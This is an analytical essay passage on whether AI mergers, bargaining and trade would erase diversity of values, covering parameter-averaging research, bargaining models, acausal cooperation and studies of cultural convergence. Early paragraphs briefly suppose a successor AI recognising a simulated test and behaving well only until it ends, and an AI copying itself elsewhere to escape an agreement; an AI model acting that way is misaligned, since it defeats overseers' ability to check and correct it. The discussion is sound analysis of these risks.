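Two AIs might be able to merge without first working out what their goals are. Each could judge a successor's behaviour during training, and the successor could learn to satisfy a weighted combination of their judgments. But good behaviour in training doesn't prove that the successor will behave well once it controls everything. The two AIs could test it in a simulated world, but a very capable successor might recognise the simulation and behave well until the test ended. People face much the same difficulty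 when they want to know whether an AI is safe.

Greater intelligence might help solve this problem, and the pressure to solve it could be strong. AIs whose goals were easy to isolate and check could form alliances that others couldn't join. This pressure would favour simple goals. It is probably easier to prove that an AI aims to make paperclips than that it aims for what people would want after careful reflection, so the values that merged most easily might also be the least varied.

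AIs may even find it harder than people to keep agreements. People have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from a court, but a program that can copy itself to another computer might break an agreement and disappear. AIs could also differ from each other more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

Another objection is that if coordination improves gradually, AIs will merge gradually too, and people may notice the concentration of power while they can still do something about it. Before AIs can merge perfectly, they may spend a long time coordinating only somewhat better than people. During that period they would still have reasons to use laws and markets, since war does serious harm even to the stronger side. Gradual improvement makes a sudden merger less likely, but many small mergers could still lead to the same result. If each one gave its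 members an advantage, people who wanted to stop the process would have to give up that advantage.

An AI's owners may also prevent a merger. AI safety researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Dai points out in his post on coordination that such an AI apparently couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way. Suppose two AIs that obey different companies merge. If either company can shut down the joint AI, it can threaten to do so unless the AI gives that company's interests more weight. If neither company can shut it down, both have lost control of it.

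Dai regards this as a problem for AI safety, because a corrigible AI might lose out to rivals that were free to merge. Corrigibility could also protect diversity, because as long as owners insist on control, their AIs can merge only if the owners agree on who controls the result. AIs that answer to the same person don't need such an agreement, so corrigibility wouldn't prevent the growth by copying that Dai described.

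### Do the halves of a brain trade?

Krier's picture of millions of AI advocates bargaining for their users depends on the advocates staying separate. In a social media post, he argued that people overrate individual intelligence, since most innovations come from cooperation and competition. He also argued that one model can't do everything, because running it costs money and it can process only a limited amount of text at a time. He expects most of the value of AI to come from products that adapt models to particular users.

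*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, replies that markets are a way round human limitations. People can't copy what they know into each other's heads, so they specialise, negotiate and write contracts. An AI that had mastered contract law could share the relevant parameters (the numbers in its network that hold what it has learned) with another AI as easily as copying a file. The essay argues that a mind that can observe all its own parts has no need for prices or property rights inside it. It adds that a few general models already beat specialised ones at nearly every task, so there is little reason to train many different AIs.

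Several commenters replied that even a general model needs local context to do a particular job. One copy might know a company's internal documents and its customers' preferences, while another knew a rival's secrets. People can copy this context from one AI to another, but the second eventually runs out of room. If the copies learn by changing their parameters, they may become so different that they can no longer exchange skills directly. One commenter asked how an AI could know that parameters it received from another AI would serve its interests. Another commenter expected a great deal of fraud between AIs.

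The essay's author answered that most jobs require little local knowledge, because people become competent at most of them within about three years and much of what they learn applies throughout the profession. An AI could summarise the knowledge specific to a job, and one system might hold the context for many jobs and switch between them. A commenter suspected that new contexts would appear at least as fast as models became able to absorb them. Neither had measurements to settle the question.

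But agents with different knowledge can still have the same values. Two copies of an AI may work for different departments and know different things while wanting exactly the same result. They would have to exchange information, and might use internal prices to decide which of them got scarce computing power, but they wouldn't need a contract to stop one exploiting the other. Two identical models with different owners may have more to bargain over, because each is trying to get a better deal for its own owner. Local context could therefore keep many copies distinct, but to preserve many value systems, Krier's advocates would also have to stay loyal to the people they represented.

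### Averaging neural networks

Researchers can already merge neural networks literally, by averaging their parameters. If two networks have the same design, each parameter of the merged network is

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the corresponding parameters of the two parents, and λ is the second parent's share.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, used this method to combine models trained on different preferences. They started with several copies of one pretrained model and trained each to maximise a different reward. For example, they trained one copy of the language model LLaMA-7B to write complete news summaries and another to write accurate ones. By varying λ, they could produce a range of compromises from only two trained models. The usual alternative is to train a new model for every mixture of the rewards.

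The averaged models did almost as well as the directly trained ones. The comparison measured how far the whole range of models fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news summaries, against 0.340 for direct training, and did slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1.176 against 1.186. The method also worked for a simulated humanoid, with one parent rewarded only for speed and another penalised for forceful movements, although direct training on an equal mixture was slightly better.

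Rame and colleagues wanted to serve people with different preferences, including those whom a single average model serves badly. The parent models still exist after the merger, so the method increases the number of available models. They warn that the parents must share a pretrained starting point, and that the method fails for networks trained from scratch. Their theoretical results cover only preferences that are weighted sums of the rewards used in training.

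#### When the average is a bad compromise

Averaging what two parties would do isn't the same as maximising the average of what they want. *Bone Soups* (2025) shows the difference with a small example, in which two rewards depend on a pair of numbers, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). The average of these points is (2, 0), but the second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first, so the best compromise with equal weights is (2, −0.6). Moving there from the simple average raises the average reward from −3.5 to −2.6. The simple average falls short because it reflects each party's favourite point but not how much each cares about moving away from it. If the parents are first trained on 60–40 mixtures of the two rewards, each favouring a different reward, their average is about (2, −0.58),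 which is close to the best compromise.

Averages can fail much more badly in practice. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained two controllers for a simulated running robot, each to score well by a different artificial teacher's standard. The standards were nearly the same: one gave the two parts of the reward weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other reversed them. The controllers started from the same parameters, though not from a pretrained model. Mixtures that gave either controller an 80% share scored between 2,300 and 2,450 points by the first teacher's standard and about 1,500 by the second's. The equal mixture scored only 820 and 498.

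Adikari and colleagues got better compromises by learning a model of each teacher's preferences, then training new controllers on weighted sums of the two. On a scale that gives two thirds of the weight to the less satisfied teacher, the best of these controllers scored about 4,900, while the equal mixture works out at about 600. The comparison favours the trained controllers because it uses their best runs. This method is much closer to Dai's proposal than averaging is, because it combines the goals and then builds a new agent to pursue them. But the researchers knew the teachers' true preferences and could score the result against them. Two rival AIs couldn't be sure of each other's preferences, so they would find it much harder to check their successor.

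#### Compromising before the merger

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, found similar failures in language models. They merged a model that gave short answers with one that reasoned at length, hoping the result would do either on request. The merged model tended to answer like the original model with the larger share, whatever the user asked for. When they merged a mathematics model with a programming model, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50% as the programming model's share grew, and no mixture matched both the mathematics model at mathematics and the programming model at programming.

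The mergers worked much better when each parent trained on a mix of 70% its own material and 30% the other's. In a longer version, the researchers merge the models, train new specialists from the merged model, and merge again, which keeps the specialists from drifting too far apart. These models differed in skills and habits, not in moral views, but if conflicting values behave the same way, parties that wanted to merge by averaging would first have to become more alike.

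Models that already weigh their goals similarly are easier to average. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained models with different weights on being helpful and being harmless. To imitate a model with a 70% weight on helpfulness, for example, they averaged the ones trained at 60% and 80%. Over a range of targets, the averages differed from directly trained models by 1.14 points on the combined measure, compared with 1.69 points for the nearest existing model. In half the comparisons, they detected no difference between the average and the directly trained model. At a 90% weight on helpfulness, however, the average fell well short. They trained each model only once and used a fairly small base model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

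Many AIs couldn't merge by averaging. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists identical designs and a shared pretrained starting point among the conditions for success. Two AIs built separately by rival companies would usually meet neither. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that even models with a common origin can lose their abilities under five leading merging methods, and links the losses to differences in how the models represent their tasks internally. AIs like these could still build a successor from scratch, but they would have to pay for training it as well as checking it.

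Averaging also seems to become less useful as the number of parents grows. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, cites a finding that the first few specialists deliver most of the benefit of a merger. According to *Will it Merge?* (2026), some training survives a merger far better than other training, regardless of which model it is merged with, and how well it survives depends closely on what the base model already knew. If the same is true of values, a merged AI might keep the common ones, which its base model had encountered many times, and lose the unusual ones, even if the parties had agreed to give them equal weight.

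## When does a compromise erase the values it combines?

A value can stop shaping the world even if the people who hold it stay independent and agree to every step. This can happen when they trade what they most want for a larger amount of something that several parties like moderately well. Hybrid goods, which serve two value systems at once, are the simplest case.

### Bliss and freedom

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two people with a galaxy each. One is a hedonist and would make everyone in her galaxy as blissful as possible. The other cares about freedom and would create a society of perfectly free people. Each could make their society a little more like the other's without losing much of what they care about.

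To illustrate when such a deal benefits both of them, suppose the hedonist owns 70% of all resources and the freedom lover owns 30% (the numbers are invented). Both have linear values, and neither sees any value in the other's ideal society. They could also build a mixed society, which gives each of them a fraction h of the value that their own ideal would get from the same resources. Without a deal, each builds their own ideal, and their utilities are 0.70 and 0.30.

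If each puts one unit of resources into the mixed society, each gives up one unit of their ideal and gets two units of the mixture, worth 2h. Both gain if 2h is more than 1, so the threshold is h = 0.5. Below the threshold, no other split can help them both either. If a fraction m of all resources goes into the mixture and the rest into the two ideals, the parties' utilities add up to

(1 − m) + 2hm = 1 + (2h − 1)m

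Without a deal, the total is 1. When h is below 0.5, any amount of mixing lowers the total, so at least one party must lose. If h is 0.4, for example, the parties make no deal, and both ideals survive.

If h is 0.6, both can gain. Putting everything into the mixture would cut the hedonist's utility from 0.7 to 0.6, so she would accept only a partial mixture. Suppose a fraction a of the resources goes to pure bliss and the rest to the mixture. The hedonist then gains 0.4a − 0.1, and the freedom lover gains 0.3 − 0.6a. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of these gains, sets a at 0.375, so the mixed society gets 62.5% of the resources. The hedonist's utility rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and the freedom lover's from 0.30 to 0.375, but nobody builds a society devoted to freedom alone.

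Other bargaining rules would also eliminate the ideal of freedom. As long as each ideal receives some resources, both parties can do better by turning one unit of each into two units of the mixture, so a deal that leaves no further gains for both can give resources to at most one ideal. With h at 0.6, the hedonist would refuse any deal that left no pure bliss, so freedom must be the ideal that disappears.

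Nash's rule gives these results for different values of h:

| h | Pure bliss | Mixture | Pure freedom | Hedonist's utility | Freedom lover's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.706 | 0.306 |
| 0.60 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.70 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. At h = 0.51, each party gains less than 0.01, yet the share of resources devoted to pure freedom falls from 30% to nothing. There are still two kinds of society, but they are more alike than before the deal because the mixture contains a good deal of bliss. From about h = 0.82 up, only the mixture remains. A mixture that benefits every party can therefore make outcomes less diverse with everyone's consent.

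The freedom lover could preserve an example of his ideal with little loss to either party. At h = 0.6, replacing two units of the mixture with one unit of each ideal lowers the value each party gets by 0.2 units. Devoting 1% of all resources to a purely free society and 1% to the other party's ideal would therefore lower each party's utility by 0.002. But a strictly linear freedom lover has no reason to accept even that loss, because he values the first free society no more than the millionth.

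Better technology may make the threshold harder to pass. Hedonists and people who think wellbeing means getting what you want can agree today on curing diseases, because health helps people feel pleasure and get what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that such agreement will probably break down once people can pursue very specific goals very precisely. The life with the most pleasure might be a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires. If so, blending values would be most attractive early on, while the parties' ideals were still crude.

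### A good that everyone values a little

The threshold falls as more people take part. If n people each put one unit into a shared good, each gets n units of it for the one she gave up. Each person gains if she values a unit of the shared good more than 1/n as much as a unit of what she would otherwise have made.

Each of Forethought's million galaxy owners values a galaxy of flourishing strangers a thousandth as much as a galaxy of her own copies. This is a thousand times the threshold of a millionth.

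Forethought calls the shared good "consensium". It is a *moral public good*, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but might give less without that assurance.

A larger model shows how the number of people affects what they make. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, so each has $10,000. Each person's utility is the same as in Forethought's model of basics and copies, with a small term added for consensium:

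√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x and y are again her own spending on basics and copies, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. She values a dollar's worth of copies five billion times as much as a dollar's worth of consensium.

| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
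| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people act together, everyone else gives a dollar for each dollar that one person gives. The resulting $10 billion of consensium adds 0.05 to her utility, twice as much as spending another dollar on copies would. She stops spending on copies and cuts her spending on basics from $400 to $100, but her utility still rises from 260 to 505.

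In this model, consensium gets no money unless at least five billion people take part. If people cared more about it, a smaller group would be enough. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will reach a few billion. It therefore sees value in dividing power among thousands, millions or even billions of people.

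Having more independent value-holders can paradoxically reduce diversity, because it gives each of them a stronger reason to make the same thing as everyone else. If ten billion people can coordinate, they all make that one thing instead of filling the universe with ten billion kinds of copies.

The result could be more or less uniform, depending on which values people share. Consensium might be one ideal experience repeated everywhere, or it might be many civilisations full of adventure and beauty. If everyone cares a little about variety, people could agree to produce variety as their shared good.

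People may also gain more by cooperating with a smaller group. Suppose a billion of the ten billion people are nationalists from the same country. Each values a dollar spent on copies of herself at 1, a dollar spent on her nation at 0.01, and a dollar spent on consensium at 0.0001. If each nationalist gives a dollar to the nation, the total is worth 10 million to each of them. If all ten billion people give a dollar to consensium instead, the total is worth only 1 million to each nationalist. If other people felt the same way about their own countries, the universe would contain a handful of large national projects instead of a single universal one.

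#### Getting everyone to pay

People can try to organise this without force through an *assurance contract*, which obliges them to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract needs everyone's signature, one stubborn or confused person can stop it, but if it needs only 90%, people may refuse to sign in the hope that others will pay.

Forethought modelled a contract of the second kind for 1,000 people who value consensium 1% as much as copies. It would take effect only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001% as much as copies, the chance was 0.001%, even though each signer would get benefits she valued at $900 for every dollar she paid.

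Some people might change their values to avoid paying. If you expect an organiser to offer a contract to everyone who cares about consensium, you could alter your mind so that you no longer care. The organiser would then have no reason to include you, and other people would pay for what you used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would want consensium or fund it. The organiser could discourage this by promising in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, but people might alter themselves before the promise was made.

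Forethought therefore prefers taxation, at least for now. Taxes solve the free-rider problem, but they also take money from people who don't care about consensium. Those people have less to spend on their own projects and get nothing they value in return, so uniformity no longer has everyone's consent.

Private projects are more likely to survive if people don't respond much to prices. Today, people rarely give a much larger share of their income to a charity when they learn that it does far more good per dollar than they thought. Forethought suggests that they may spend a fixed fraction on shared causes. If they keep doing this, coordination won't draw more money away from their private projects, no matter how much more consensium a dollar buys.

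Spreading power can also reduce spending on shared goods. A dictator with limited private wants has to satisfy them only once before spending the rest on other things, while a billion people with the same wants have to satisfy them a billion times first.

### Cooperation without contact

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that agents who can't communicate may still have reason to pursue the same compromise. The argument starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people get the same letter and must reply without consulting each other. Anyone who cooperates adds $2 to each of the other nineteen people's payoffs, and anyone who defects adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. But each person gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do.

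Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory instead evaluates an act by what you should expect to be true if you do it. If the other players think very much as you do, your decision to cooperate is evidence that they will too. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds *superrationality*.

Oesterheld combines this with a premise from physics, that the universe, or a multiverse containing it, is probably vast. It would then contain many beings who reason about such problems the way we do but are too far away for any contact with us. Some of them may care what happens here, and some of us may care what happens there.

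Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little of it remains. She can either achieve 1 more unit of what she wants or create a happy society, rich in art and science, that gives distant agents 100 units of what they want. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things but also of suffering. Each could do more for the other's values than for their own. If they reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too.

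The evidence needn't be strong if there are enough agents. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more of them to do so.

Oesterheld then argues that superrational agents should give their own values no special weight. If one favoured its own values, it would have to expect the others to do the same, and they would all miss chances to give each other slightly more than they kept for themselves. He concludes that they should all maximise the same sum of everyone's values, weighted so that everyone gains equally. He is only moderately confident of this and has no formal proof. Maximising this shared sum would be much like the merger Dai described, except that the agents would remain separate and never meet.

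Widely shared values would probably receive more resources under this compromise. Loyalty to a particular country would get almost no weight in a sum over the whole multiverse, but concern for welfare or justice might be common enough to get a great deal. Oesterheld accepts that agents who care only about their own peculiar projects would lose from this shift. Other agents might protect such projects if they valued them strongly up to some level and cared about shared concerns after that.

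Oesterheld also recommends moral pluralism. Although he is mainly a utilitarian, he thinks a mixture of values would come closer to the common compromise than utilitarianism alone. Each agent's values would then be more varied, but agents would differ less from one another. What they did could still vary from place to place, since the person in the world with little suffering would create art and the art lover would relieve suffering.

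The main objection is that our decisions may be correlated only with those of near-copies of ourselves. Such agents would mostly share our values, so we would gain little from cooperating with them. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory. That is true, but they might still apply it differently to such an unusual question.

Forethought expresses the possible gain from this kind of cooperation as a ratio:

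correlated agents who share your consensus values / correlated agents who share your private values

If you are correlated only with copies who share all your values, the ratio is 1 and you gain nothing, but it could be enormous if you are correlated with many kinds of agents who share only the consensus values. Forethought's writers disagree about how large the ratio is because they disagree about how closely people's private values are tied to the way they make decisions.

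The idea attracts them partly because it would remove the incentive to free-ride. Someone who spent her money on copies of herself would have to expect all the agents who reasoned like her to do the same. Even a dictator would have a reason to fund consensium, so values could become uniform in this way even if power were concentrated.

Anyone who accepts causal decision theory can reject the argument at the start. Those who accept the argument still don't know what distant beings want. Oesterheld also acknowledges that much of his analysis assumes perfect correlation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject says the idea isn't currently among the centre's research priorities.

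### When the blend is worse

Parties may also care about what a compromise would do to them. In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science-fiction novella by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a human ship meets two alien species. The Baby-Eaters eat their own young and think this is right. The Super Happy People want to eliminate suffering, partly by altering human minds. They are also willing to change themselves, so that each species ends up with some of the others' values.

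The story has two endings. In one, humanity goes through the change. In the other, humans destroy a star to cut off the route to most of their worlds, killing a great many people.

Some of the characters think that people who could no longer suffer would have lost something essential to being human, so they consider the Super Happy People's proposed blend worse than staying apart. A calculation based only on how much people dislike pain would leave out this loss and show humans clearly gaining from the plan.

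The arithmetic from the bliss and freedom example shows why such a party would refuse. If a mixture is worth some fraction of each party's ideal, both can gain only if the two fractions add up to more than 1. The fraction is zero for a party that sees no value in the mixture, and negative for one that finds it repugnant. The other party's fraction can't be higher than 1, so no amount of mixing can benefit them both. The humans and the Super Happy People could then cooperate only by other means, such as trading resources while leaving each other's minds alone.

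### Does a value survive as a weight?

When parties merge, each one's values survive as a weighted part of the new agent's goal, and for many purposes that may be enough. If Tomasik's custodian gives enough weight to the ecologists' wishes, it will keep protecting ecosystems after the ecologists are gone. The forests might even be safer, because living ecologists could sell their land or lose interest in nature. An ecologist who only wants forests to exist has little reason to mind that she no longer owns them.

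But giving values a weight doesn't guarantee them a share of the resources. Suppose the hedonist and the freedom lover merge when h is 0.6. To carry out their deal, the merged agent needs weights of 0.6 for the hedonist's values and 0.4 for the freedom lover's. With those weights, pure bliss and the mixture score the same, so the agent also needs an instruction to split the resources 37.5% to 62.5%.

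Suppose that new technology greatly improves both pure ideals but not the mixture, so h falls to 0.4. Two independent owners would end the deal and go back to building their own ideals. A merged agent that maximised its weighted sum would score each unit of pure bliss at 0.6, and each unit of pure freedom or the mixture at 0.4. It would therefore devote everything to bliss, and the freedom lover would get nothing, even though their values still had a weight of 0.4.

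The parties could prevent this by reserving a fixed share for each ideal, or by using a formula with diminishing returns. But they would have to anticipate the problem, since after the merger no freedom lover would be left to demand new terms.

A person's values can also change in ways that a fixed weight doesn't capture. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes two reasons someone might help the poor. She might care about that cause in particular, or she might want to do whatever is best and believe that helping the poor is best. In the second case, she would switch to another cause if she learned it was better. A merged agent that gave a fixed weight to helping the poor would preserve her current cause but not her willingness to reconsider it.

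Even someone who never changed her mind would have to make her values more precise before a merger. Two people who both want as much pleasure as possible may disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant, including some that nobody has ever had, or about what sizes and types of brain produce pleasure most efficiently. An independent hedonist could settle such questions as they came up, but the parties to a merger must either answer them in advance or let the merged agent decide.

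They could tell the agent to pursue whatever each of them would want after careful reflection. The agent would then have to predict how each person would have reflected, including which arguments would have persuaded her and how far she would have been willing to move from her original views. Different predictions could lead to very different goals, and she would no longer be there to object if the agent chose badly.

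The weighted sum also doesn't record who wanted what. An agent that gives half its weight to bliss and half to freedom might have come from a merger between a hedonist and a freedom lover, or between two people who each cared equally about both. Only the first merger would have ended a disagreement, but the agent would behave the same in either case, and nobody could tell from its goal alone which merger had produced it.

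So a weight can preserve some of what a value-holder wanted to create without preserving the value-holder. The exception is a party that wants people with its values to go on existing. If the ecologists cared enough about this, their custodian might raise new ecologists and give them a forest to manage. They could argue about what nature is worth and revise their views. But unless the custodian's goal also required giving them lasting control of the forest, it could take the land back whenever it found a use that scored higher.

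## Do trade and contact make values more alike?

The hedonist and the freedom lover kept their values when they made a deal, and changed only what they built. Real trading partners may gradually come to want the same things without planning to. Surveys suggest that countries' values become slightly more alike when they trade more with each other. Yet values across the world have moved further apart since the 1980s, mostly on questions of personal freedom. AI models already give very similar answers to many questions, but probably because of how companies train them rather than because of their effects on each other.

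### Countries that trade

Maystre, Olivier and colleagues (2013), in *Product-based cultural change*, compared answers to the World Values Survey from 31 countries in two periods, 1989–1993 and 2000–2004. They define the cultural distance between countries i and j on a question as

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − Σₖ fᵢ(k) fⱼ(k)

where fᵢ(k) is the share of people in country i who choose answer k. This is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each country, give different answers. If 80% of people in one country and 60% in the other answer yes to a question, there is a 48% chance that both people say yes and an 8% chance that both say no, so the distance is 44%.

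Across 30 questions and 416 pairs of countries, the average distance was 53% in the later period, about half a percentage point lower than in the earlier one. The drop is small, but most pairs are within a few points of the average, and half a point is about a quarter of the standard deviation between pairs.

Countries whose trade with each other grew faster became more alike. Maystre and colleagues' estimates imply that when two countries' trade doubles relative to the size of their economies, the distance between them falls by about 0.17 points, a third of the average decline. The estimates allow for migration, phone calls, internet access and differences in income. The link is stronger for products that vary in style, such as clothes, films and cosmetics, than for uniform goods such as raw materials. It is also stronger among younger people, according to an interview with Maystre's co-author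 Olivier (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2015).

Maystre and colleagues propose an explanation based on what people buy. Suppose two countries have different religions, but each also has some secular people. When trade opens, a company can sell secular entertainment in both countries, while each religion's products still sell mostly in one. Companies therefore make more secular products, which makes a secular life more attractive.

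Parents in the model want their children to share their tastes, and they try harder to pass on those tastes if they would lose more by failing. More secular products give secular parents more reason to try, so the number of secular people grows, and companies respond by making even more secular products. Parents in a small minority have reason to try especially hard, because their children will mostly meet people with different tastes. This extra effort can keep a minority from disappearing, but it may not be enough once trade opens.

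Under some conditions, a temporary period of trade can permanently change a country's values. By the time trade stops, people's tastes have changed, so local companies go on making secular products.

The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. Two countries might trade more because their tastes have already become more alike, or joining the European Union might lead them both to trade more and to adopt similar laws. An earlier working paper with the same title, *Product-Based Cultural Change*, tried to isolate the effect of trade with an instrumental variable, something that should affect values only through trade. Across 79 countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in trade between two countries reduced their cultural distance by 0.43 standard deviations.

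#### Learning from democracies

*Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy* (Tabellini and Magistretti, 2024) has a better test of causation. Cargo ships have to sail around continents, but planes can fly over them. So as air freight improved after 1960, trade grew most between countries whose sea routes were long compared with their air routes. A country's location doesn't depend on how democratic it is, so this growth helps separate the effects of trade from the causes of trade.

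In 116 countries between 1960 and 2015, an 80% increase in trade with democracies over five years raised a country's democracy score by about 4 points on a scale from −10 to 10, the gap between Malaysia and Canada in 2010. Trade with non-democracies had no detectable effect, so countries didn't simply become more like whoever they traded with. A longer version of *Economic Integration and the Transmission of Democracy* also finds, using survey data, that trade with democracies increased citizens' support for democracy.

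The effect came from imports rather than exports, and it was larger when the democratic partners grew faster and spent more on public goods. Tabellini and Magistretti think that foreign goods, especially well-made ones, can persuade people that democracy works. But they treat trade as a proxy for a wider exchange that includes people, capital and ideas, so the goods themselves may explain only part of the effect.

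### Values have diverged worldwide

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that countries' values grew further apart during decades of globalisation, although we might expect trade to make them more alike. The study used answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread of countries' average answers grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

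The spread in values grew most on questions about whether people should be free to depart from what their group expects. It increased by 141% on the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable. When each country first took part in the survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis thought obedience was an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis thought so.

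Countries' values can grow further apart even when they change in the same direction. Canada and Hong Kong were about equally rich in 2000, and both doubled their income per person by 2020. Over that period, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

#### How both findings can be true

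Maystre and colleagues compare pairs of countries with other pairs, so their finding about trade could hold even if every pair were diverging, as long as pairs that traded heavily diverged less than the others.

The studies also cover different countries. About two thirds of those in the trade study are European, and Jackson and Medvedev find that countries in the same region have become more alike. In their data, the link between countries' closeness on the map and the similarity of their values grew from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standard scale between the first and last rounds of the survey. Trade may have contributed, since countries trade heavily with their neighbours. *10 years’ cultural variation of Croatia from pre to post accession* cites a finding that new members of the European Union became much closer to the old members between 2001 and 2008.

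The two measures of difference can move in opposite directions. Suppose half the people in each of two countries approve of divorce. A random person from one country then has a 50% chance of disagreeing with a random person from the other. If approval later rises to 90% in one country and 70% in the other, that chance falls to 34%, though the countries' averages are now 20 points apart. Maystre and colleagues allow for this problem by controlling for disagreement within each country when they estimate the effect of trade. But the fall in disagreement within countries may explain part of the half-point fall in average distance.

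Jackson and Medvedev found that a country's score on a globalisation index didn't predict how far its values were from the world's typical values. This is a weak test of trade's effect, because a country could become more like its trading partners while moving away from everyone else. Their study also can't show what would have happened without globalisation. Wealth had a clear association with distinctive values in Europe, but no significant association in Asia or Africa.

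The divergence may also be ending. Most of it took place by the fifth of the survey's seven rounds. In 33 countries with data from each of the last three decades, values were more spread out in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the spread did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

#### Water on a seed

Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago suggests that wealth may widen differences by letting people live as they always wanted. In *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, he compares modernisation to watering a seed, which helps the plant grow but doesn't determine what kind of plant it will be. A rich family that values closeness can buy a house big enough for three generations, and a rich person who values independence can afford to live alone.

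Talhelm expects wealth to change behaviour that depends directly on money, such as divorce, in similar ways everywhere, and to widen differences in attitudes. But according to *Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* (2026), a news report on his research, differences in behaviour have also widened within China. Regions that traditionally grew rice, which required neighbours to cooperate on irrigation, have more large households and fewer people living alone than regions that grew wheat. This gap has grown since the 1980s, even though far fewer people now farm.

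Education may do more than wealth to spread Western values. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna report in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) that better-educated people hold values closer to those of English-speaking countries and Western Europe. They found no such pattern for income, and education wasn't significantly associated with similarity to China, Russia or India. The study covers nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, according to LSE (2026), the university where Muthukrishna works. Part of the pattern may arise because people with Western values are more likely to seek higher education.

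### Copying your neighbours

Contact can make people more alike and still leave lasting differences. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed how in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), using a simple computer model:

1. Put a village on each square of a ten-by-ten grid. Give it a culture with five features, such as language and dress, and choose one of ten possible traits at random for each feature.
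2. Pick a village at random, and then pick one of its neighbours.
3. Let them interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they match.
4. If they interact, the first village copies one trait on which it differs from the neighbour.
5. Repeat this until no village can change.

Two villages that match on two of their five features have a 40% chance of interacting. If one copies a trait from the other, they match on three features, and the chance rises to 60%. Villages with nothing in common never interact, so the process ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

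With these settings, Axelrod found that about three cultures survived on average. When each feature had 15 possible traits, about 20 cultures survived, because more neighbours had nothing in common at the start. With only five possible traits, a single culture took over. Fewer cultures also survived when villages could interact with others further away.

Klemm and colleagues showed in *Global Culture* (2003) that if villages occasionally change a trait at random, these borders usually disappear and one culture eventually takes over. A random change can give two neighbours something in common, so they can start copying each other again. But very frequent random changes keep the villages different.

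Axelrod's model fits the finding that countries have become more like their neighbours while staying different from distant countries. It fits the growing worldwide gap in values less well, because the villages in the model never change in order to be different. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that some countries may do this, for example by emphasising their religion to distinguish themselves from the West.

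In Axelrod's model, differences between villages survive because villages interact less when they have less in common. AI could remove that barrier. Moorhouse and MacAskill pointed out that parties with very different values may have the most to gain from trade, and AI advocates that could find such parties and translate between them would bring together people who now have little contact. Those people might then copy more of each other's values, or they might let their advocates handle the contact and copy nothing.

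### More choice, less difference

The economist Tyler Cowen accepts that trade makes societies more alike but thinks it usually gives the people in them more to choose from. He argued in *Creative Destruction* (2002) that critics of globalisation tend to look at differences between societies and overlook the variety within each one.

Suppose one town has 100 noodle shops and another has 100 bakeries. After they start trading, both towns have 50 of each. The towns are now the same, but their residents have twice as many kinds of food. Trade can also help people create something new. Cowen's examples include the steel bands of Trinidad, whose musicians made drums out of oil barrels.

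Cowen also sees losses from trade. Some traditions depend on a small community's confidence in its own way of doing things, and contact with a larger culture can destroy that confidence. If the noodle makers all close because their children prefer bread, neither town gains any variety.

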